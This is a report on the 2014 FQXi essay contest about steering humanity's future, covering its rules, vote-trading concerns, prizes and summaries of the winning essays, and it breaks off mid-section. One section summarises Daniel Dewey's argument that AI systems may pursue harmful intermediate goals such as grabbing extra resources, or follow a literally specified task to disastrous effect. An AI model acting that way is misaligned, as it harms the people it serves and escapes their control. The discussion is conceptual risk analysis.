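# The 2014 FQXi Essay Contest "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?"

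## How the contest worked and who won

In 2014 the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a nonprofit that funds research on basic questions in physics and cosmology, held an essay contest called "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?". Anyone could enter. FQXi received 155 essays and gave prizes to 16. First prize went to Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist at Nordita in Stockholm. Springer later published the main prize-winning essays as a book. Its editors credit the contest with inspiring the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially from advanced AI.

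The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded FQXi with $6.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation, a charity that aims to reconcile science and religion. Tegmark has said the money came without conditions. Some accounts date the founding to 2005, but Aguirre, Foster and Merali give 2006, the year FQXi began making grants, in the Springer book *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* (2016). They describe FQXi as an institute for questions that ordinary funding agencies avoid because the work is uncertain and crosses disciplines.

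FQXi's essay contests, its more public side, began in 2008 with one on the nature of time. According to *Competitions*, from FQxI (as the institute now spells its name), the next four were about the limits of physics, whether reality is digital or analog, which assumptions physicists should give up, and whether information is more basic than matter. The sixth contest, in 2014, was the first to ask about human affairs.

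Researchers in a small field were already studying part of that question. Their central concept was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count if civilization later recovered in full. Much of the early work came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. In 2013 FHI ran a prize competition for student thesis proposals on what its *Competition Results* called humanity's "collective wisdom". In February 2014 Anders Sandberg of FHI forwarded FQXi's call to a mailing list for futurists (*Essay contest*, 2014).

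### The call and its sponsors

Bleak futures are common in books and films and hopeful ones are rare. FQXi meant the contest to counter this imbalance and avoid "potentially self-fulfilling prophecies of gloom and doom". In the official rules, *Foundational Questions Institute's Essay Contest* (2014), the organisers suggested these questions: What is the best state humanity can realistically reach? What is the plan for getting there, and who carries it out? Which technologies does the plan need, what are their risks, and how can people reduce them? "Technology" included practices and techniques as well as machines. Entrants could choose other questions within the theme.

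To fit FQXi's purpose, every essay was supposed to touch on physics, cosmology or a neighbouring field, such as complexity or the philosophy of physics. FQXi also warned entrants not to use the broad topic as an excuse to write about a pet subject. A physicist with a favourite theory could easily meet the requirement while ignoring the warning, and Hossenfelder (2014) thought that some had. In *FQXi essay contest 2014*, a blog post from shortly after entries closed, she found it "quite a stretch" to turn the question into a case for one view of natural law over another. She had dropped an idea of her own about the uses of quantum gravity, which she considered impractical and partly an advertisement for her research.

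FQXi's four partners were Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype; the Peter and Patricia Gruber Foundation; the Templeton Foundation; and the magazine *Scientific American*. FQXi now credits "Future of Life" alongside Tallinn, but that name did not appear in the rules of early 2014. Scientific American's *Is Reality Digital or Analog?* announced that the magazine had joined as a co-sponsor for the third contest. For the fifth, according to Scientific American's *It from Bit or Bit from It?*, co-sponsorship meant that one of the magazine's editors sat on the judging panel and that the magazine considered the top essays for publication. In 2014 FQXi again promised that the magazine would consider winners' essays for publication, but it kept the judges' names secret.

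Hossenfelder suspected that the partners had influenced the choice of topic. She remembered Tallinn speaking at FQXi's 2011 conference about AI as a threat to humans, and his sincerity impressed her, though she did not share his worry. Her suspicion is reasonable, but her only evidence was the list of partners. Aguirre and colleagues thank Tegmark and FQXi's managing director, Kavita Rajanna, for helping to develop the contest and do not say who proposed the question.

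### From entry to final ranking

FQXi took entries from 9 January to 18 April 2014. The body of an essay was limited to nine pages and 25,000 characters, not counting spaces. Authors could add a page of references and up to two pages of technical endnotes. Each person could enter once, alone or with co-authors. FQXi checked the submissions against the rules and posted the eligible ones in its public forum, usually within ten days. Each essay appeared with its authors' real names and short biographies.

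Each entrant with an eligible essay and each FQXi member (scientists and science communicators whom the institute has invited to join) received a code for scoring the other essays from 1 to 10. The deadline for these "community" ratings was 30 May, but several entrants mentioned an extension in the forum, so the voting probably ran somewhat longer. Members of the public could also score essays, but their scores did not count directly towards a prize.

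The final had 40 places. An FQXi member's eligible essay became a finalist automatically if the member had rated five other entries and left a suitable comment on each. The remaining places, which were the majority, went to the essays with the highest community ratings among those that had at least ten ratings. FQXi promised to enlarge the final if members' essays took more than 20 places, so that other entrants kept a fair share.

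A panel of experts ranked the finalists. FQXi asked the judges to give one third of the weight to relevance and two thirds to interest. With R for an essay's relevance and I for its interest, both on the same scale, that gives:

score = (1/3)R + (2/3)I

Interest counted twice as much as relevance, so an essay with 9 for relevance and 6 for interest would get 7, while one with those scores reversed would get 8. "Interest" covered originality, technical correctness, rigorous argument, and clear writing that a well-educated non-specialist could enjoy. FQXi also told the judges to deliberate, so the formula was probably more of a guide than a calculation. Even so, the weighting meant that a fresh idea could beat a more direct answer to the question. No part of the score measured how likely a plan was to work.

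### Competitors as raters

The procedure's weak point was that authors rated their competitors. An author near the cut-off for the final could gain a place by marking down a rival, and because each essay had few votes, a single hostile score could shift its average considerably. If an essay has ten ratings and one reader gives it a 1 instead of a 7, its average falls by 0.6 points.

Neil Bates, an amateur who had entered the 2011 contest, complained to FQXi about this conflict of interest in *Thank you FQXi, but I have concerns* (Bates, 2011). The leading essay, Bates pointed out, had a community average of only 5.4, from 34 ratings. Bates's own essay stood at 3.6 with the community and 6.5 with the public. Bates asked for separate figures for authors and FQXi members, to show which group was marking lower, and for raters to justify their scores.

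The averages are weaker evidence than Bates hoped, because honest but severe readers would also give low marks. The harm comes from selective down-voting, because equally low marks for every essay would leave their order unchanged, and an average can't show whether the down-voting was selective. Bates, who won nothing, accepted that readers might take the complaint "with a grain of salt".

For the 2014 contest, FQXi banned collusion, vote trading and mass down-voting. Offenders could lose all their votes and, in extreme cases, be disqualified. It is hard to tell from outside whether anyone marked rivals down, since raters did not have to reveal their scores. Mutual help is easier to find, because authors discussed it openly in the forum. One entrant posted a ten-step scale for rating the essays of authors who said they had rated that entrant's essay. In the same post, the entrant accused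 other authors of self-interest, claiming that no essay with an average below 3 deserved so low a mark and that nearly every essay above 4 deserved a higher one.

Another entrant told Laurence Hitterdale, who went on to win a commendation, that they had raised his essay in the rankings to make it more visible and had done the same for several others. Someone else gave a fellow author a high score as a "boost" and asked for a reading in return. Authors who were short of ratings also asked for them directly, as one would expect when an essay needed ten to qualify.

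None of these posts proves that anyone made a trade that broke the rules, but they make it hard to read the community ratings as simple judgements of quality.

The damage was limited because the panel alone ranked the finalists. One author, congratulated in the forum for coming third in the ratings, won no prize. The more serious problem was that there was no appeal under the rules when a good essay missed the final. FQXi has since changed the system. In its contest *How Quantum is Life?* (2025), at least two readers chosen by the institute score every eligible essay, and authors stay anonymous until the prizes are announced. These readers can also recommend finalists, and their assessments are there "in case of any rating fraud" (FQxI, 2025).

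### The prizes

FQXi advertised one first prize of $10,000, two second prizes of $5,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000. The judges could also give up to two special commendations of $1,000. FQXi ultimately awarded one first prize, two second prizes, six third prizes, five fourth prizes and both commendations, or 16 of a possible 20 awards. If it paid the advertised sum for each, it spent $39,000 instead of $42,000. FQXi had reserved full discretion over the winners and does not seem to have explained the change.

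FQXi also invited winners in the top three prize classes to become members, if they were not members already. Under the 2014 rules, membership would have given them the members' route into the final of a later contest.

FQxI lists the winners alphabetically within each class, so the order inside a class says nothing about rank.

| Prize | Author | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sabine Hossenfelder | How to Save the World |
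| Second | Daniel Dewey | Crucial Phenomena |
| Second | Jens C. Niemeyer | How to Avoid Steering Blindly |
| Third | Alexander Hoekstra (with Preston Estep) | The Leverage and Centrality of Mind |
| Third | Mohammed M. Khalil | Improving Science for a Better Future |
| Third | Travis Ty Norsen | Back to the Future |
| Third | Dean Rickles | A Participatory Future of Humanity |
| Third | Rick Searle | The Cartography of the Future |
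| Third | Tejinder Pal Singh | Enlightenment Is Not for the Buddha Alone |
| Fourth | Tommaso Bolognesi | Humanity Is Much More than the Sum of Humans |
| Fourth | Jonathan J. Dickau | Recognizing the Value of Play |
| Fourth | George Gantz | The Tip of the Spear |
| Fourth | Flavio Mercati | U-Turn or U Die |
| Fourth | Georgina Parry | Smooth Seas Do Not Make Good Sailors |
| Commendation | Robin Hanson | Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly |
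| Commendation | Laurence Hitterdale | A Rope over an Abyss |

Estep's name is missing from FQXi's list but appears in the Springer book. Another entrant referred to the essay by both names in the 2014 forum, so the list probably just left out a co-author.

The commendations to Hanson and Hitterdale are harder to explain, because FQXi had reserved them for "non-professional and/or non-academic" entrants. Hanson is an economics professor at George Mason University and was a research associate at FHI. Hitterdale has a doctorate in philosophy, though that does not make him a working academic. *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much* (Hanson 2014) reported the $1,000 award in one line, dated 20 August, without giving a reason, and no explanation from FQXi has come to light. One guess is that the judges counted an economist as a non-professional in a contest run by physicists. Another is that they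 used the award, which the rules also call a "discretionary prize", to honour two essays that had not made the main list. The category had been vague for years, and Bates had complained in 2011 that FQXi had no clear way of identifying amateurs. People outside universities did not depend on it to win, since the main prize-winners included contributors with backgrounds in software, business, and audio and video production.

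### The book

The volume, dated 2016, is part of Springer's Frontiers Collection, a series on open problems in science for scientifically literate readers. It has an introduction by the three editors and a chapter for each of the 14 essays that won a first, second, third or fourth prize. Aguirre and colleagues invited the winners to expand their essays and add technical detail for a more professional audience, so a chapter may differ from the text the judges read in 2014.

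The book does not include the two commended essays, by Hanson and Hitterdale. Its preface and introduction do not mention the commendations, and its appendix of winners omits both names. Readers who know the contest only from the book will therefore miss Hanson's answer, that humanity can do very little to steer the future.

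## Essays on artificial intelligence, extinction and collapse

Daniel Dewey's "Crucial Phenomena" won one of the two second prizes. It draws more directly on existing research on existential risk than the other main prize-winning essays do. Dewey worked with Bostrom at FHI and held a research fellowship on machine superintelligence. His essay argues that governments should fund science on the few features of the world that will do most to determine how large humanity's future is.

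Dewey's essay opens with a story about Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who asked the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, then which of them they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. Dewey writes that a single researcher can often answer that they lack the money or the skills, but a whole society does not have this excuse because it decides where the money goes.

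### Why the size of the future matters

Dewey's argument has three premises. The first is that more of a good thing is better, and the gains do not shrink quickly. The second is that a good thing is worth the same whenever it happens, so a happy life in the year 20014 counts as much as one in 2014. The third, a factual claim, is that the time after 2100 could hold vastly more good things than the time before it, because the universe should stay usable for billions of years and technology could open up the resources of the solar system and then the galaxy. Dewey concludes that if people today can influence that long future, doing so is probably much more important than influencing the years up to 2100.

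A billion years is nearly 12 million times as long as the 86 years between the contest and 2100. Even if the population never grew, an action that raised humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by one in a million would be worth 1,000 years of human life at the present scale, more than ten times the rest of the century.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people to the world is not good in itself, so the huge numbers matter much less to them. Dewey did not try to settle the matter and referred readers to a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The conclusion is also conditional on people having this kind of influence, and Hanson, in *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, doubted that they have much of it.

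### From maxipok to Aim for Large

Dewey built on Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule works best if the likely futures are either very good or very bad. Bostrom conceded that people need a more complicated calculation if many futures in between are about as likely.

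To apply maxipok, someone has to decide what counts as a "desirable" future. Dewey wanted something easier to measure and proposed size:

size = duration × breadth

Dewey's rule, "Aim for Large", is to maximize the probability that humanity's future is Large instead of Small. A Large future is both long and broad, meaning that humanity lasts a long time and controls a large amount of matter, energy and other resources. A Small future is either short or narrow. Dewey assumed that people with enough time and resources would find something good to do with them, and did not think that size was valuable in itself.

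He checked the new rule against Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes. Extinction makes the future short, and permanent stagnation keeps it narrow. Humanity might also reach technological maturity and then collapse, or squander its resources through bad luck or foolishness. In all these cases, the future's size reflects what is lost. The exception is a future in which people replace themselves with machines that have no experiences and then spread across the galaxy, because that future is long and broad but has nobody in it to enjoy it.

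An example with invented numbers shows how this exception can change which policy is chosen. Policy A gives an 80% chance of a vast, long-lasting civilization, but in half of those cases it consists only of machines without conscious experience. Policy B gives a 60% chance of a vast civilization, always with conscious beings in it. Every other outcome is extinction. Aim for Large favours A, by 80% to 60%, but Maxipok favours B, by 60% to 40%, because Bostrom counts a civilization without conscious beings as a catastrophe. If "humanity" excludes machines without conscious experience, A's chance of a Large future drops to 40% and Aim for Large favours B too.

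Dewey conceded that some Large futures are bad, that the machine case makes this clear, and that the definition of "humanity" is "surely normatively loaded". He still thought the rule worth having because a future's size is an unusually useful clue to how good it is. That is fair for extinction, which would eliminate both size and value. The rule is weaker for AI, because defining "humanity" means answering the hard question of what is worth preserving.

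The rule also gives no basis for choosing between two Large futures when one is far better than the other. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a later essay series, separates "surviving" (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from "flourishing" (improving the future if humanity avoids them). It argues that work on flourishing is roughly as high a priority as work on surviving, because there is more room for improvement and fewer people work on it, although progress is probably harder.

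Another objection is that the rule is too ambitious. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of this field, calls Bostrom's definitions of existential risk "techno-utopian". The approach it criticises treats a failure to realise humanity's potential as a catastrophe, and preventing that failure as an overwhelming duty. Aim for Large has the same feature in a plainer form. Many people would not call it a disaster if a few billion people lived well on Earth for a billion years and never left, but the rule classes that future as narrow and therefore Small, along with extinction.

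### Crucial phenomena

The size of humanity's future depends on how the world works as well as on human choices, since the same act can be harmless or fatal depending on the facts of nature. Dewey pictures a game in which Humanity and Nature each make moves, and Humanity would gain a great deal from a peek at some of Nature's. The facts most worth seeing are the "crucial phenomena," which strongly affect how long humanity lasts or how far it spreads. Plate tectonics is not one of them, because a different arrangement of continents would hardly change either.

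He adapted the term from Bostrom's "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a need for a major change of direction. In *Crucial Considerations*, Bostrom gives the example of a traveller who discovers that the magnet in a compass has come loose, so the needle may be pointing the wrong way.

Dewey sorted the phenomena by whether they mainly affect duration or breadth, and by whether they are limiting or transformative. Limiting phenomena set bounds that people cannot move. Transformative ones determine what happens when people make a particular choice.

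| | Limiting | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The decay time of protons, which could put an end date on any civilization | Whether a particle accelerator yields only knowledge or creates a "strangelet" that turns Earth into a dead lump of strange matter |
| Breadth | The density of dust between the stars, which affects the cost of reaching other solar systems | Whether self-copying space probes would waste large parts of the resources in space |

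Limiting phenomena still affect decisions. For example, if humanity has less time than it thinks, it may wait too long to use what it has saved. But transformative phenomena are the more urgent subject, because a single decision made in ignorance of them could be humanity's last.

Dewey recommended public funding for research on crucial phenomena, with priority for those that have the largest effects and require decisions soonest. He preferred science to private expertise partly because governments will make many of the decisions and need evidence that the public can check.

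### Engineered organisms and AI

Dewey chose two subjects for this research. The first was "biological instability", meaning how vulnerable people and ecosystems are to organisms that biologists create. The historical record suggests that natural mutation does not easily produce an organism that could wipe out humanity. Perhaps few such organisms are possible, or perhaps many are possible but evolution can't easily produce them. The difference matters because engineers could create organisms that evolution cannot. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to read it if such an organism had appeared. Dewey cites a 2010 paper on this effect, which its authors call the "anthropic shadow".

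His other subject was how fast AI will improve and how easily people could misuse it. Aguirre and colleagues wrote in their introduction to the book that threats such as AI had "barely even entered serious public discussion". Dewey gave three reasons to expect large, sudden jumps in ability:

- An ability may need several ingredients at once. While developers wait for the last one, the others may go far past the level required. If computers are already much faster than necessary when someone finds the missing algorithm, the first working system will be very powerful or very cheap.
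- Children have a set of basic mental skills with which they learn many others from their culture. An AI system with those skills could learn from books and websites, and would quickly pick up whatever people had not yet automated.
- AI research is itself mental work, so AI should eventually be able to do it. Better AI would then do better research, which would produce still better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

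By "misuse" Dewey mainly meant accidents. AI systems with very different tasks might take the same harmful intermediate steps, because things like extra resources are useful for almost any task. It is also hard to write a task that a superintelligent system could carry out exactly as written without causing disaster. Dewey thought such accidents could even cause human extinction, though he left open whether the problem would prove real.

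Dewey considered biology more urgent than AI. He wrote that biologists were already making new and harmful agents, and that escapes from laboratories with the highest security level were "shockingly common". The chance to control new techniques before they spread might soon pass. AI seemed far from two thresholds, presumably learning from culture and automating AI research. But he wanted work on AI to start early too, because the problem was more puzzling and he saw no attractive policy for it.

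### Dewey's expectations and AI in 2026

AI has passed the first threshold. The main AI models of 2026 begin their training by learning to predict text, much of it written by people, and gain a wide range of skills from doing so. Dewey was right about the source of these abilities but less accurate about the pace, since they arrived over several years and many generations of models.

The automation of AI research has begun but is incomplete, so it is too early to say whether the feedback Dewey described will produce an intelligence explosion.

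Dewey ranked issues by how near the decisions about them were, and he put AI second because it seemed far off. That reason no longer holds. His concerns about biology do not depend on how fast AI improves.

### Objections in the forum

Another entrant complained that Dewey had picked two "hot topics" and given no clear direction, and asked for a short list of things to work on. Dewey answered that biology and AI were the short list, and that he had no solutions to offer because people knew too little about the problems. His reply is consistent with the essay, but a government that funded the research would still have little idea of what to do with the results.

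Tommaso Bolognesi, who won a fourth prize, found "breadth" vague and asked how anyone could say when humanity had ended if people gradually merged with machines. This is another version of the problem of the empty civilization.

Edwin Klingman, another entrant, did not expect AI to become conscious and thought it could do serious harm without superintelligence. He warned that Google or the US National Security Agency could use it to destroy privacy, and that governments could use it to extend their power. Dewey agreed that social phenomena might be crucial but doubted that anyone could soon build a theory good enough to predict how governments would behave. Klingman had the stronger argument, because a government that used AI to make itself permanent could stunt humanity's future even without an accident, and being hard to predict does not make that risk less important.

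Robert de Neufville, whose own essay was about extinction, wrote that people need better institutions as well as better science. Dewey agreed, especially about the need for institutions that turn knowledge into action, and said he would ask colleagues at FHI about designing institutions.

One entrant in the contest, which was run by physicists, argued that uniting quantum mechanics with relativity would do more for humanity than any other advance. Dewey replied that he loved physics but would rather speed up epidemiology, because pandemics were a growing risk and theoretical physics had "little to no urgency".

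### Avoiding disaster before seeking gains

Dewey wanted knowledge for future decisions. Hitterdale, in *A Rope over an Abyss*, offered a rule for acting now: avoiding a bad outcome takes priority over producing a good one. Rick Searle, a third-prize winner who reviewed several entries on a blog, summarised Hitterdale's reasoning. The quality of human life stayed much the same for most of history, but this century will probably bring either extinction or long-held dreams such as very long lives and machines that end drudgery. Even these could turn out badly if they arrive before people have controls in place.

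The weak point is the claim that life is unlikely to stay about the same. Hitterdale relied partly on the judgement of eminent people. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at around 30% or more, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization even odds of lasting to 2100. These are informed guesses about different events. In the forum, Bolognesi also questioned why danger should end after one great transition when others may follow.

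Hitterdale told Dewey that Aim for Large might be too ambitious for this century and that maxipok might be the most people could follow. The practical difference is small, because Dewey's two research subjects are both extinction risks and humanity has to survive before it can spread. A strict safety-first rule has its own problem, though, because some gains, such as a better vaccine, also reduce danger.

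In the forum, Hitterdale suggested starting with *Now for the Long Term*, a report by an Oxford University commission, and its proposal for a climate coalition of countries, companies and cities. People in those cities could press for action and ask others to join. Dewey suggested writing duties to future generations into law. Hitterdale agreed that persuasion would not last without institutions, but saw building them as a later stage.

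### Extinction as a collective action problem

De Neufville's "One Cannot Live in the Cradle Forever" explains why that later stage is so hard. He wrote that avoiding nuclear war and environmental catastrophe would be relatively easy if humanity were one person with all its present knowledge, but humanity is billions of people with different interests. Everyone has a stake in survival, but nobody has the main responsibility for it, and each would prefer that others make the sacrifices.

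In another example with invented numbers, a programme to prevent pandemics costs 50 units and is worth 2 units to each of 100 countries. The total benefit is 200 units, but a country that paid for it alone would lose 48. Each country may therefore wait for another to act, even if all of them fully understand the danger. Better science of the kind Dewey wanted would not remove this obstacle.

De Neufville also used an estimate by the physicist Richard Gott of how long humanity may last. Gott assumes that the present is a random moment in human history, so it has a 95% chance of falling outside the first and last 2.5%. In that case, the time remaining is between 1/39 of the time already past and 39 times as much. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. The method leaves out everything people know about the present, including the existence of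 nuclear weapons.

De Neufville also argued that, without evidence that humanity is unusual, advanced civilizations are probably common and short-lived. Dewey replied on the forum that humanity's existence is no evidence that intelligent life is common, since any observer must live in a universe with at least one intelligent species. De Neufville agreed that his argument was probably a mistake, but he still saw theoretical reasons to fear that civilizations do not last.

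De Neufville's remedy was public pressure, because governments left to themselves "mostly serve well-funded lobbies". But campaigning is a collective action problem too, since it takes each campaigner's time and benefits everyone. He hoped that writing about the risks would raise awareness, which may help but does not remove each person's incentive to leave the campaigning to others.

### A store of knowledge for survivors

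Jens Niemeyer, an astrophysicist at Göttingen who won the other second prize, considered what to do if prevention fails. In the chapter that Aguirre and colleagues published, he argues that people now store nearly all new information digitally and could lose most of it in a global disaster. A worldwide power outage lasting more than a couple of weeks might be enough. He calls this loss "digital amnesia" and proposes a permanent repository of human knowledge to protect against it.

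Niemeyer set three main requirements. The repository must be partly autonomous, so that AI, with human supervision, can keep organising new knowledge into linked maps that readers can explore in breadth or depth. It must be accessible to everyone, whatever their wealth or politics. It must also be robust enough to outlast a global disaster. Survivors would need to read and copy the data without computers, data connections or electricity. The contents would have to assume no prior knowledge, beginning with lessons in reading and writing.

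To meet the last requirement, he suggested storing the knowledge in layers, like an onion. The outer layer would hold many copies of simple instructions for survival and basic technology, along with directions to the next layer, which might be in local data centres. Each layer would teach people enough to recover the one inside it. Underground vaults at the core would hold the most detailed material, and full recovery might take centuries.

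The repository would have uses long before any collapse. In the near future it would help students and researchers, who now must choose between broad but shallow sources such as Wikipedia and deep but narrow courses. Over several decades, the effort to agree on what knowledge is essential could lead to a minimum body of knowledge that everyone has a right to see. In the far future, survivors could use the repository to restart society after a comet impact, an epidemic or a nuclear war. If people ever settle other worlds, they could take a copy.

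Searle called this probably the best essay of those he had read. It is the most concrete plan of the four, but its details are not quite consistent. Niemeyer's example of an outer layer is a stock of cheap solar-powered tablets, which are computers and need electricity. They would also wear out long before the end of a recovery that took centuries. Printed books or engraved plates would work better for the first lessons. Niemeyer admitted that access after a disaster was a serious unsolved problem and called for a research programme on it.

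Niemeyer proposed inexpensive first steps, with volunteers beginning the collection while research institutions worked on the design, and a body such as UNESCO giving recognition later. A repository would not protect against the extinction risks that worried Dewey, because it is useful only if someone survives. It could, however, keep a terrible collapse from becoming permanent, and so from counting as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

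## Essays on whether and how a society can steer itself

Sabine Hossenfelder (2016), the first-prize winner, argued in *How to Save the World* that ideas are plentiful and that the hard part is turning them into action. While Niemeyer wanted to protect knowledge that people might lose, she was more troubled by their failure to use the knowledge they have.

Hossenfelder argued that human brains did not evolve to foresee what happens when billions of people act at once, so anyone who wants to know the wider effects of a decision has to look them up. Even if the facts are public, finding and understanding them takes time and energy, and the person who makes the effort gets little back. She therefore saw no point in scolding people for being uninformed. She also thought that attempts to educate them had failed, writing that people put up with risk and uncertainty but "don't tolerate science lectures".

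She was just as blunt about organisations that study global problems. She referred readers to FHI's list of existential risks but wrote that the institute had "next to no influence on the future of humanity". She said the same of the United Nations' Global Pulse and similar data projects, because they collect information without feeding it back to the many people whose actions matter. She gave no evidence for her claim about FHI, which assumes that research has influence only by reaching the general public. An institute can also have influence by persuading a few officials, donors or engineers.

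People who are short of time rely on snap judgements. Hossenfelder cites a Princeton study in which participants glimpsed photographs of political candidates and judged how competent they looked. These judgements predicted very well who would win. She wanted to give people something better to base their snap judgements on, rather than stop them from making them. Dieters already do something similar when they pin a photograph to the fridge to remind them of a distant goal when they decide whether to eat.

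### The priority map and its feedback loop

Hossenfelder's tool is the "priority map", a personal record of what someone values. For now, a questionnaire would cover health, social life, political attitudes and taste, as well as how much risk and uncertainty the person accepts. The owner can change the map and choose which parts to share. It works in a loop with three parts:

1. A user fills in the map.
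2. Institutions that study society publish what they know as correlations between actions and priorities. In return, they examine the parts of the maps that users share and look for conflicts between priorities, which can be a sign that something is badly organised.
3. When a decision has effects too wide for the user to foresee, the user checks it against the map and sees at a glance how well it fits. The decisions that people make in this way then change the system.

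One of her everyday examples is whether buying fair trade coffee works towards something the buyer values. She gives no formula, but a weighted sum shows how the loop could handle the question. Suppose a shopper gives a weight of 0.5 to farmers' pay, 0.3 to a low price and 0.2 to the environment. An institution estimates, on a scale from −1 to 1, that choosing fair trade over ordinary coffee scores 0.6 for pay, −0.4 for price and 0.1 for the environment. Then:

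match = (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × −0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.20

The result is positive, so the shopper sees a green light and can buy the coffee without reading a report. If many shoppers share their maps, the institution may also find that many care about farmers' pay but still buy the cheaper packet. Sales figures alone would show only that the cheaper packet sold well.

Hossenfelder thought such conflicts could serve as early warnings. She quoted a mortgage broker from the time of the 2008 crisis who felt "sick to my stomach" about the loans the business was making. Nothing in the financial system registered that feeling, but maps that recorded the tension between keeping a job and acting rightly might have.

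Her plan for getting there has five steps:

1. Scientists make maps of what they consider good research and good researchers, and software compares these with data on publications and collaborations. A hiring committee could match keywords from applicants' papers with its members' interests instead of looking for familiar names.
2. Universities close the loop. The shared maps produce a measure of scientific success that changes as scientists' views change.
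3. Everyone else gets a map, with social, political and personal values added.
4. Institutions close the loop for society as a whole.
5. Brain implants replace the screen, so that people can feel whether a decision fits their priorities.

Scientists are a sensible group to start with. They have the same problem, with more papers and applicants than they can read, and much of the data is already public. A failure in academic hiring would also do less harm than a failure in politics.

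### Who supplies the answers

The loop depends on the accuracy of the correlations that institutions provide. In the coffee example, a rival institution might find that fair trade hardly raises farmers' pay and assign a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The match would then drop to −0.05, and the same shopper with the same values would see a red light. Hossenfelder expected providers to disagree and trusted the scientific method to correct them over time. She conceded that academic research did not yet work well enough for this, which was another reason to begin with scientists. But a shopper cannot wait years for a dispute to end. Showing a range would be more honest than showing a single verdict, though a range is harder to read.

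A forum commenter whom Hossenfelder addressed as Robin, almost certainly Hanson, pointed out that providers may also slant their figures, and he doubted the whole approach. He wrote that people had spent decades building tools that ask users for their preferences, and that most were not good. Useful ones, such as Google and satellite navigation, hardly vary from person to person, and those that do vary tend to learn from past choices.

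Hossenfelder replied that the existing tools were a beginning. Users could correct for slanted sources by asking whether they shared a provider's values and whether it had a good track record. "People aren't stupid", she wrote. This is hard to reconcile with her essay, because checking a provider's record is the sort of laborious work she says people skip. An auditor could do it for them, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the auditor.

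Other entrants doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle. De Neufville wrote that people fight over the steering wheel because they want to go to different places. Another entrant felt that one person's choice makes only a tiny difference, however well informed it is. Hossenfelder agreed with de Neufville that better information was not sufficient, but maintained that it was necessary.

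She also denied wanting to manipulate people, saying that the map compares a decision with the user's own values. The tool would become manipulative if someone else's values entered the score and the user could not see or remove them. This could easily happen. One entrant who liked the idea wondered whether regulations should require the tool to present some global priorities too. Implants would make the problem worse because they would convey the score as a feeling, which is harder to question than a number.

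A slanted priority map could mislead people without changing their opinions. If a coffee company secretly paid a provider to raise its brand's score, a shopper who still cared about farmers could buy the wrong coffee for years.

### Hanson's river

Hossenfelder believed that a society could learn to steer once information became easy to get. Hanson, in *Look hard then steer slightly*, expected humanity to steer little in any case, and advised people to work hard at foreseeing what will happen if they do nothing.

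He compares humanity to a person holding on to a log in a wide, fast, murky river at night, with rough water ahead. Most places are out of reach, so the swimmer should look for those within reach, try to work out what is hidden under the water there, and choose without waiting too long. Wishing for a different river or simply making for the best-looking spot won't help.

Hanson argues in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* that humanity has little control over its future because people coordinate badly. The future is the sum of everyone's actions, but people coordinate those actions less well over larger scales of space and time. There is no world government, and organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. Hanson claims that today's world is almost the same as it would have been if distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

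Hanson would therefore first forecast what will happen if nobody makes a special effort to change the future, and only then look for a small change that avoids the nearest danger. He has elsewhere recommended this to futurists as the usual method of economists, who make a best guess about what will happen and then ask whether changing one thing would improve it. "Do nothing" has to mean that nobody makes a coordinated effort for the sake of the distant future, since people will go on inventing, voting and having children.

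Another entrant suggested testing the claim about the past by imagining history rewound to 1900, without wild cards such as a major asteroid strike. The test is how many of the plausible twentieth centuries would end in something like the real year 2000, with six billion people, cheap computers and almost no use of nuclear weapons in war. Probably not all of them would, since one Cold War crisis could have ended differently. That would show that history was open, but not that anyone could steer it.

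The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is better evidence against Hanson because it shows that worldwide coordination sometimes works. But it also fits his advice quite well, since scientists had identified one specific danger and governments took one limited step to avoid it.

Hanson thought that seeing the rock was hard and deciding which way to swim was easy. *Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history*, a post on an effective altruism forum, tentatively concludes that seeing obstacles is easier than steering around them without hitting other obstacles. Its examples of people who saw problems correctly include abolitionists and environmentalists, although it acknowledges that groups with bad forecasts may have disappeared sooner. The post disagrees with Hanson less than it seems to, because he said that choosing a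 direction is easy, and a swimmer who chooses correctly can still hit the rock.

### What deliberate steering might destroy

Steven Kaas and Steve Rayhawk, who had worked together on the economics of self-improving AI, worried about what would happen if people did take control of the future. They wrote that many processes already steer it, including competition between firms and natural selection. When engineers replace part of an ecosystem or a society with something they only partly understand, they often find that the old part did a job nobody had noticed.

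The same can happen with morals. People who try to build a better world rely on their sense of what is better, and processes they have never noticed may have formed that sense and kept it sound. If the project destroys those processes, the planners may no longer be able to tell that their vision has gone wrong.

Hossenfelder's map could do this in a small way. Friends who argue about whether a purchase is fair may change each other's minds about fairness. If they each check a map instead, they will act more consistently on the values they have recorded but have fewer chances to revise them. People can change their maps at any time, but they still need a reason to want to.

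Kaas and Rayhawk's remedy was to develop tools for finding hidden steering processes. They proposed to divide the possible states of the world into a "steering" part and a "steered" part that partly affect each other. In a simple version, with s for the steering part and w for the rest:

next s = f(s, w)
next w = g(s, w)

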